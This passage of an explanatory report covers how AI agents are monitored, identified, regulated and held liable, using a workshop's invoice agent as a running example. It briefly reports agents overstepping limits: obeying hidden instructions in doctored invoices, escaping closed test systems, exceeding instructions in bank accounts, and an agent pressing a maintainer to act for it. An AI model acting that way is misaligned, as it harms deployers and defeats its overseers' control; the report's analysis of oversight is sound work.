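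Even a complete set of requests wouldn't show what happened in the outside world. In a February 2026 study of agents on its API, Anthropic found some that appeared to trade cryptocurrency on their own, but it couldn't determine whether any trade took place. Anthropic believes many apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests, but it couldn't reliably separate tests from real use.

A builder's choices can further limit what the developer can see. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let the user choose between different developers' models. If the user switches partway through a job, neither developer receives all of it. A builder can also buy access through a cloud provider, which then holds the account and sends the bill. The developer may not learn who the builder is, and what else the developer can see depends on its arrangement with the cloud provider.

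If a customer's agreement bars the developer from storing data, software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can look up the request later if a victim reports an attack.

### Monitoring for misuse

Developers receive far too many requests for people to read, so they monitor mostly with software. Classifiers can block an answer or flag an account, but a classifier that checks each request separately can miss harm spread across many requests, such as the divided-up attacks of the 2025 espionage campaign.

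A developer can also look for patterns across customers without having staff read their text. Anthropic did this with the tool calls in its February study:

1. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk and its autonomy from 1 to 10.
2. Anthropic grouped similar actions and calculated each group's average scores.
3. Its software removed groups with too few calls or too few customers.

One remaining group consisted of agents that retrieved patients' medical records, with an average risk of 4.4 and autonomy of 3.2. Another involved code for stealing API keys, disguised as a normal product feature, and scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

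The last step protects customers, since a group with a single member could reveal one company's business. But it also removes anything that only a few customers do, which is how a new kind of misuse usually starts. Staff couldn't read the customers' data to check Claude's scores, so they tested its judgement on Anthropic's own data where possible. The method works well for finding what agents commonly do, but investigators need something closer to the original text to catch a particular fraud ring.

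That text also contains honest customers' secrets. The workshop's invoices show what it pays for timber, and a misdirected email might mention an employee's illness. Neither the employee nor the timber supplier accepted the developer's terms. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5 favours investigation over confidentiality, so a law firm that has promised its clients stricter confidentiality would have to use another model.

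### The 2025 AI Agent Index

People who are neither customers nor developers depend on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues' index is the most detailed survey of that material. They began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30 that could do most of a task independently, that the public could use without programming, and that had many users or an important company behind them. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were business platforms.

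For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields on subjects such as its legal terms, abilities, autonomy and safety. They used only public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four agents.

Of the 1,350 fields, 227 had no public information, and most of these gaps concerned safety. Eight fields per agent covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of those 240 were empty:

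| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public, so a customer comparing two products can't tell whether a company didn't test its agent or tested it thoroughly and didn't publish the results.

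Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code, so the number depends on what qualifies as a separate card. Other companies relied on the card for the underlying model. Such a card has little information about the invoice agent, because the model's developer tested the model without the workshop's bank login or the bookkeeping company's harness.

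The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. They found none for four agents from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n that can act autonomously. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw them from use. If the workshop ran one agent for invoices and another for deliveries, it might have to halt deliveries to stop a bad payment.

Ten agents showed customers a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary. For many business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

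Most of the agents had no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were AI, and business platforms generally left disclosure to the customer. The workshop and its software supplier may each assume that the other handles disclosure.

The index describes products as they stood on December 31, 2025, and many have changed since. It also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. It follows a broader and less detailed edition for 2024, and there was no sign of a third by early December 2026.

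### How an agent identifies itself to a website

When a browser requests a page, it sends a short text called a user-agent string that names the browser, but any program can send any name. Six of the 30 agents in the index sent strings like those of Google's Chrome browser, from the kind of internet addresses that homes and offices use. Seven have a stable, published name and a published list of addresses, which a website can check.

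A digital signature gives stronger proof. In the index, only ChatGPT Agent used one. Suppose it visits a timber merchant's website to compare prices:

1. OpenAI has created two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. Before a request leaves, OpenAI's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request, such as the website's name and the time. It attaches the signature to the request.
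3. The merchant's server gets the public key and checks the signature against the same parts.
4. If they match, the sender holds OpenAI's private key and nobody has altered the signed parts.

A signature copied from this request would fail on another merchant's website, because the name would be different. The server can also reject a signature that is more than a few minutes old.

With RSA, one of the methods the signing standard allows, anyone can check a signature but only the key's owner can make one. In a small example, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The software condenses the signed parts into a number, say 5. It calculates 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The merchant calculates 14^3 = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the condensed number. If someone had altered the request so that it condensed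 to 6, the check would still give 5 and the merchant would reject the request. Anyone could guess a private key as small as 7, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

The signature proves only which company's agent sent the request. The merchant doesn't learn which customer the agent is working for or what it has been asked to do. If an attacker hijacks the agent, OpenAI's software will still sign its requests.

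Signing is also easier when an agent's browser runs on its builder's servers. ChatGPT Agent's browser runs on OpenAI's servers, so the private key can stay there. An agent that runs in the user's own browser has to sign through the builder's servers or keep a key on the user's machine, where the user could copy it.

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs where not to go. Staufer and colleagues found that agents working for a user often ignore it, since their developers argue that the agent is only doing what the user could do. The makers of one product, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past systems that block bots. The researchers found no clear statement about how 16 of the 30 agents behave on other people's websites.

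Builders have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a website can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Amazon has fought two companies over this.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. In August 2025, Amazon complained to Perplexity that Amazon's conditions require agents to act transparently in its store, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Amazon alleges that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

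On March 9, 2026, a federal judge barred Comet's agent from protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4.

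The Ninth Circuit's reversal of the injunction depended largely on where the requests to Amazon came from. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description, in which Perplexity's agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's store. Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity's servers sent no requests directly to Amazon. Perplexity could therefore see the customer's Amazon pages, while Amazon received requests from the customer's browser.

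The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed its computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this a question of first impression, meaning the court had no earlier ruling to follow. The judges kept their answer narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with its own users.

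On September 10, the appeals court left its ruling in place after Amazon asked it to reconsider (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case continues in the lower court.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

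The block shows that a website can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. It also shows why Meta might not want Muse to identify itself, since a site can more easily refuse an agent that does. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Amazon's interest is partly security, but it also objects that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages.

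### JPMorgan's refusal

Banks have more to lose from an unrecognised agent. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors on October 13, 2026, that the bank would not let just any outside agent in because that was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank is blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them.

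JPMorgan's spokesperson described a narrower rule. The bank blocks any outside agent it detects trying to log in with a customer's details. It still supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open banking providers, which connect other software to bank accounts. An agent could therefore still learn a balance, but the spokesperson didn't mention payments.

Other large US banks are also restricting agents, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*. There is little evidence of harm so far. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents had accessed JPMorgan customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this.

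A side effect of the policy is that an agent may get through if it logs in with a customer's password and looks like a browser, but will be blocked if it identifies itself. If the workshop banks with JPMorgan and its agent uses the bookkeeper's login, the payments could work for months and then stop when the bank's detection improves.

A bank can avoid this by giving agents their own connection. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and place trades. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. The bank can tell when an assistant is acting and limit what it does, and customers don't have to share their passwords.

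Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing a protocol called Poppy for similar purposes. It covers how an agent identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission. But such a standard doesn't oblige Amazon or JPMorgan to give the agent access.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to make agents more visible. They differ in who would receive the information and how easily someone could escape them:

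| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which company runs the agent, and possibly for whom | Websites, banks and other agents | Anyone whose agent poses as an ordinary browser |
| Activity logs | Each tool call and its result | Whoever keeps the log, usually the builder or deployer | An attacker who writes the harness; an agent that can edit its own log |
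| Incident reports | What went wrong and why | Regulators, other companies or the public | A company that doesn't notice or doesn't report |
| Standards from NIST | Little directly; they could make identifiers and logs comparable | Whoever checks that a product follows them | Companies that don't adopt them |

Identifiers would help the workshop's bank most if they also led to a person the bank could ask. If a signed payment order named the bookkeeping company, the bank could call that company about an unfamiliar payee before sending the money. An identifier that also named the workshop would be more useful to the bank, but if the agent sent it to every website, they could all track what the workshop looks at. The agent could instead name the workshop only to businesses where the workshop has an account.

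Logs reveal the most about what an agent is doing. On August 11, 2026, Anthropic gave companies a way to retrieve full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their programmers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) points out that the logs can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the access an agent used. If the invoice agent logged in with the owner's password, the log would show a successful login, and a reader would have to know that the agent shouldn't have had that password.

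A log is most useful if the agent can't change it and the deployer can read it. The bookkeeping company could keep its log on a separate system and give the workshop a daily list of payments with the invoice for each. But a detailed log collects salaries, passwords and customers' letters in one place, so a thief may gain more by getting into the log than by hijacking the agent.

Incident reports spread knowledge furthest, because they let one builder fix a weakness that another discovered. But someone has to notice the incident first, and Anthropic's false murder tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Companies also have reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet. A duty to report them would help, if it defined an incident clearly enough that a company couldn't dismiss an unauthorised login as a technical fault.

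In 2026, NIST asked for information on the security of agents. Its standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they take effect mainly when a government agency or large customer requires them in a contract. The workshop is too small to require them, but it would benefit if its bookkeeping supplier also sold to customers that required them.

None of these measures would reveal much about the fraud ring if it ran an open-weight model with its own harness. It wouldn't sign its emails, share its logs or report its incidents. Its victims would still see the false invoices, and their banks would see where the money went.

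## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm?

The deployer usually bears the loss first, because the agent acted through its accounts with its permission. It may recover some of the money from the agent builder, but is unlikely to recover any from the model developer. Contracts explain much of how the loss is divided. Legislation matters more when an agent injures someone or damages their home.

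### The contracts

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for judging where a person should review the model's output. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate. Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits, business or data, and each side's liability for other losses is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

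Suppose the bookkeeping software company paid Anthropic $30,000 last year, and a fault in the model makes the company's agents send $400,000 of customers' money to the wrong accounts. Even if an arbitrator blamed Anthropic for everything, the software company could recover at most $30,000. If it sells the invoice agent to the furniture workshop for $50 a month on similar terms, the workshop can recover at most $600 from the software company, which is less than one $840 timber payment.

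The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that their use of the model infringes intellectual property. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its usage policy. The text of an invoice is an input, because the builder's software submits it to the model. So if someone sued Anthropic over a doctored invoice, the builder might have to pay for Anthropic's defence without any cap, even though a fraudster wrote the text. An arbitrator could read the clause more narrowly. The clause also does not protect Anthropic to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

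OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, since replaced, had a similar cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to any application they built, even if they had broken no rule. Under its November 2026 service terms, OpenAI indemnifies API customers for the model's output only against claims of intellectual property infringement, so the indemnity does not cover a payment to the wrong account.

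Some developers also state in their terms that they are not their customers' agents in the legal sense. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, and owes them loyalty and care. The principal is responsible for what the agent does within its authority. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person, but a customer might argue that the company behind it is one. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed developers' terms in April 2026, quotes OpenAI's business agreement: "OpenAI and Customer are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors." xAI's business terms have a similar clause.

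The survey found no such clause in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, but none of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty. They mostly get the same protection by making users responsible. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, makes users responsible for all "Actions" the service takes on their behalf. Google capped its liability to consumers at $200 or 12 months of fees, whichever was greater, and xAI at $100 or the fees paid.

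Large customers can ask for more. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry reports that Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge recommends requesting a warranty of accuracy for the particular use, partial compensation for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of problems the developer knows about. Barry thinks large financial institutions have the bargaining power to get all three, but that most don't use it. Under Anthropic's terms, both sides must sign a document to make such a change. The workshop can't bargain with Anthropic, but it could ask its bookkeeping supplier for a narrow commitment, such as a refund of any payment to an account the workshop never approved.

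### The EU AI Act

The contracts bind only the companies and people who accept them, while the EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the European Union, wherever they are based. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definitions cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

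Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that an agent built on another company's model involves two sets of duties. The developer answers for the model, and the company that provides the agent answers for the agent. The duties begin at different times:

| Date | What begins | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude | Model developers |
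| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine over those duties | Model developers |
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Agent builders |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and judging creditworthiness | Builders and deployers |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Builders and deployers |

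The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A high-risk agent already in use before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Builders update their agents so often that many will probably lose this exemption, although it is uncertain what counts as a significant change.

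The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement did not affect model developers. The Commission can now fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must also manage the risks of using those models in agents. But Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* found that the accompanying code of practice leaves open whether developers are responsible for harm that arises only when several agents interact.

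Enforcement also depends on staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 employees in July, 34 of them in its regulation and compliance team. The AI Office supervises an agent directly if the same corporate group developed both the agent and its model, as with ChatGPT Agent. National authorities supervise most other agents, including one like the workshop's.

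Nannini and colleagues classify judging creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not paying invoices. In May, the Commission published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that now maintains MCP, warns that a deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This could happen to a European workshop that had its invoice agent decide which private customers may pay in instalments.

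The provider of a high-risk agent will need a written agreement with its suppliers setting out what information and technical help they will give. Under the July regulation, breaching this duty can lead to a fine, but the duty takes effect only when the other duties for high-risk AI do, in December 2027 or August 2028. Even with that help, compliance may be difficult. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

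None of this would get the workshop its money back. Barry notes that the Act gives buyers no right to sue over a system that violates it, and the AI Office's fines go into the EU budget.

### Product liability from December 9, 2026

A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Products now include software and AI, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The rules cover products that go on sale or into service after December 8, 2026.

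They won't help the workshop recover a stolen payment. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of personal data. Purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business aren't covered.

By contrast, if an agent overheated the drying kiln from the earlier example and started a fire that spread to a neighbour's house, the neighbour could claim compensation from the company that made the agent, and perhaps also from the model developer as the maker of a component. A liability cap in their contracts would not limit the neighbour's claim.

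The neighbour would have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. No court has yet had to decide under these rules whether a model is defective because it sometimes obeys hidden instructions. In most countries a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released. That defence looks weak here because developers publish their own prompt injection results.

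The rules will not start everywhere on time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law by late summer 2026. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. A private party generally cannot base a claim against another private party on a directive until the country has adopted it, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old law for a while. Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), claims based on contract or negligence remain possible alongside the new rules.

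### California's law and the first court decisions

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer, the builder and the deployer. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was at fault.

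A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result without a special law. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, a company whose agent makes promises by email would struggle to explain why it should be treated more leniently.

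Software suppliers can also face claims directly. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent in the legal sense, because the employers had allegedly handed it part of their hiring decisions. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and it relied on discrimination law, so it might not extend to a bookkeeping company that pays bills.

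In its August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers, which suggests that the user may be responsible. But the case concerned hacking laws, and the court did not decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Barry writes that courts have not yet tested developers' standard terms against specific facts.

### Guidance that doesn't bind

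Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, and add technical controls. In spring 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly recommended starting agents on low-risk tasks and not giving them broad access to sensitive systems. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February, including work on how agents identify themselves.

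China has gone further towards a regulatory framework. Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes June 2026* (2026) reports that three government bodies there issued joint opinions on agents on May 8. The law firm expects disputes everywhere to depend increasingly on whether an organisation gave its agents too much power and too little supervision.

Voluntary advice can matter in such a dispute because it helps a court decide what a careful company would have done. In December, for example, the FBI advised against letting such agents make payments without a person's approval. After a theft, the workshop could cite this advice against the builder for selling it an agent that pays small invoices without approval, and the builder could cite it against the workshop for using that agent.

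### The invoice agent in three versions

In the first version, the agent obeys a doctored invoice and sends $840 to a fraudster. The fraudster owes the money but has probably disappeared. Under US commercial law, a bank can generally charge a business for a payment that passed a commercially reasonable security check, and this one came from the workshop's own agent with a valid login. The workshop would probably still have to pay the timber supplier.

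That could change if the fraudster had broken into the supplier's email account. In 2018, a US appeals court considered a similar fraud that didn't involve AI, in which one car dealer paid about $736,000 to a hacker using another dealer's email. The court sent the case back for a trial to decide which dealer could have prevented the loss with ordinary care.

The workshop's best claim is against the bookkeeping company, for letting an agent that reads strangers' emails change suppliers' bank details. The company would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable in 2026, but its contract might limit the refund to $600. A claim against the model developer would be even harder, because the workshop has no contract with it and US courts often reject negligence claims between parties without a contract when the only loss is money.

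In the second version, the agent mistakes a reminder for a new bill and pays the supplier twice, without any attack. The supplier normally has to return the extra $840, so the workshop may only need to call and ask for it. If the money had gone to a stranger who had spent it and had no other assets, the workshop would again try to recover it from the builder. They could then argue over whether the model misread the reminder, the builder should have blocked duplicate payments, or the workshop kept poor records.

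A mistaken promise is harder to undo than a mistaken payment. If the agent emails the supplier to accept a higher price for timber, the workshop is probably bound, because US law recognises contracts made by automated systems even when no person reviewed them. The workshop would have a better case if the supplier should have noticed an obvious error, such as a price of $84,000 for an $840 order. The law is unsettled on how far the supplier has to question an agent's emails.

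In the third version, the fraud ring uses its agent to bill small firms for goods they never ordered. The ring's members are liable and can go to prison, and using an agent is no defence. If the police can't find them, the victims will probably bear the loss unless a bank freezes the money in time.

A victim might also sue the builder or the developer, which have the money to pay. In 2023, the US Supreme Court held in a terrorism case against Twitter that a company does not aid wrongdoers merely by offering them a service that is open to everyone. A developer that ignored specific warnings about the ring's account would have a weaker defense, though no clear rule sets out how much it must know or how quickly it must act.

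If the ring used the bookkeeping company's stolen API key, Anthropic's terms would make the company responsible for the activity on its account. Those terms govern the company's relationship with Anthropic and do not by themselves make the company liable to the ring's victims. The victims would have to show that the company owed them a duty to protect the key and was careless with it.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

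The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose 1,000 small firms use the invoice agent, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing $5,000 to a doctored invoice. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000 a year. There are two ways to reduce it:

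| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder blocks payments to changed accounts until someone confirms them | $20,000 | 90%, or $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Every firm phones its suppliers to check their bank details | $60,000 | 95%, or $95,000 | $35,000 |

The phone calls stop slightly more fraud, but the builder's check saves twice as much overall. By Calabresi's argument, the builder should therefore be liable, but the standard contracts largely prevent this. With a cap of $600 per customer, the 20 firms robbed each year could claim at most $12,000 between them, so paying the claims would cost the builder less than the $20,000 check. The threat of liability wouldn't be enough to make the builder add the check, though it might still do so to avoid losing customers.

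In Barry's article, Khater makes a related criticism of developers' terms. Making the user responsible was reasonable when a person reviewed each output before acting on it, but an agent may complete a transaction before anyone has checked it. Under those terms, the workshop is responsible for a payment made by an agent whose code it can't inspect and whose model it didn't choose.

The argument is harder to apply when several parties control the outcome. Rescorla describes AI deployments as systems of independent and mutually suspicious parties, any one of which can make the whole system misbehave. The developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, the builder can restrict the tools, the workshop can withhold logins, and the bank can limit payees. Which party can most easily prevent the harm also depends on the case. The builder can stop duplicate payments with a few lines of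 code, but only the workshop can stop its owner from emailing an administrator password. The fraud ring's victims have no control over the agent, and the developer may be the first to notice a pattern across the ring's requests.

A court could divide the loss according to each party's fault, as US courts often do in negligence cases. The workshop would then have more reason to be careful than if the builder had to refund everything. But the court would need evidence of what the model read and why the harness allowed the payment, and the builder holds most of that evidence. Hiring an expert to examine the log would cost more than the $840 at stake.

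Insurance could settle some of these small losses without a trial. Khater expects insurers to change developers' terms sooner than regulators will, by refusing adequate cover to businesses whose AI suppliers accept none of the risk. No single workshop has the bargaining power to demand the builder's $20,000 check, but an insurer that covers thousands of them could.

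## Should developers limit how autonomous customers' agents may be?

Some researchers want companies to stop short of full autonomy, while OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured safeguards around agents that mostly run alone. The case for stricter limits is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. A single cap on autonomy is the hardest limit to justify, because it would block some harmless agents and allow some dangerous ones.

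### The case for tighter limits

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people give an agent, the more risk it poses to them. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. They collected claims about agents from products, industry surveys and research, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and considered how giving agents more control affects each value. They concluded that privacy, safety and security get steadily worse. Some benefits also grow, including efficiency and help for users, but the researchers found no clear benefit in making agents fully autonomous.

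The analysis doesn't count incidents at different levels of autonomy, so it gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't estimate how much more.

Their definition of full autonomy also varies. In their table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if the model writes new code and runs it. That would include Claude Code and Codex, even when a programmer approves every command. In their introduction, the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints", which would arguably exclude an agent in a sandbox. The furniture workshop's invoice agent doesn't meet either definition, because it can only choose among four tools. Yet if nobody supervised it, Feng and colleagues would put it at L5, the top of their scale.

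Mitchell and colleagues have good reason to single out code. A builder who supplies all of an agent's tools can block its connections to strangers, but an agent that writes its own programs may open connections the builder never foresaw. OpenAI's agents got online from closed test systems in much this way. But the doctored invoice fraud works without the agent writing any new code, so a ban on full autonomy would not prevent it.

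The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a good argument for having a person check before an irreversible act, provided that person has independent information.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wants companies to withdraw agents already on sale. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compares them to cars with defective brakes. The essay appeared on October 10, the day after Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and other unintended actions. Customers can't repair either fault themselves. But a carmaker usually knows how to fix the brakes, whereas nobody knows how to rule out prompt injection or overreach, so a recall of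 agents might never end. Most of the year's worst incidents happened in tests, so they are weak evidence about products on sale.

### Broad permission with safeguards

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes seven practices but no cap on autonomy. Under these practices, companies would test an agent on its intended task, restrict its actions, give it cautious defaults, show users what it does, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to a person, and make sure someone can stop it. The restrictions apply to particular actions. For example, a user would have to approve a large irreversible payment, and an agent would probably never be allowed to control weapons. An agent could also pause at intervals until a person renewed its permission.

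The paper offered these as a basis for discussion and left out protection against hijacking, but several of its warnings proved accurate. It warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp", and Anthropic's data on approval later supported this concern. It also suggested that an agent barred from an action might persuade a person to take it instead. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried something similar with a software maintainer.

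Stopping an agent can itself cause problems. If the workshop's agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that stops after sending two of five meeting invitations, and suggest preparing a fallback, such as an automatic message about the unfinished job.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy advises policymakers that it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer, because experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. It recommends that rules focus on whether people are able to do that.

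Anthropic also thinks its models can handle more freedom than users give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that these figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures how long the agent runs and the other how hard the task is. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to give an agent more freedom in tasks where errors could lose money, such as managing a bank account.

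Anthropic argues convincingly against requiring approval for every action, but Mitchell and colleagues ask only that people keep some control, and OpenAI's paper recommended approval only for high-stakes steps. The evidence comes largely from programming, and according to a footnote in the study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A bank transfer may be complete before anyone can intervene. To give the bookkeeper a real chance to stop a payment, the harness would have to hold the day's payments until, say, five o'clock and let the bookkeeper cancel any of them.

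### Too much power for a few companies

A developer that decides which agents may run alone also decides which businesses can operate on its model. Developers acknowledge the wider danger of concentrated power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres, expertise and products that reach enormous numbers of people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

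Developers also compete with their customers. Suppose Anthropic required human approval of every command unless the harness had an automated check that Anthropic had accepted. The rule would apply to everyone but favour Claude Code, which already has such a check, over a small rival that might not. Anthropic's subscription rules already favour Claude Code over outside agents, although mainly because of cost. A developer could answer much of this objection by holding its own agents to the same published rule, letting builders appeal, and sharing its automated check, as OpenAI has done.

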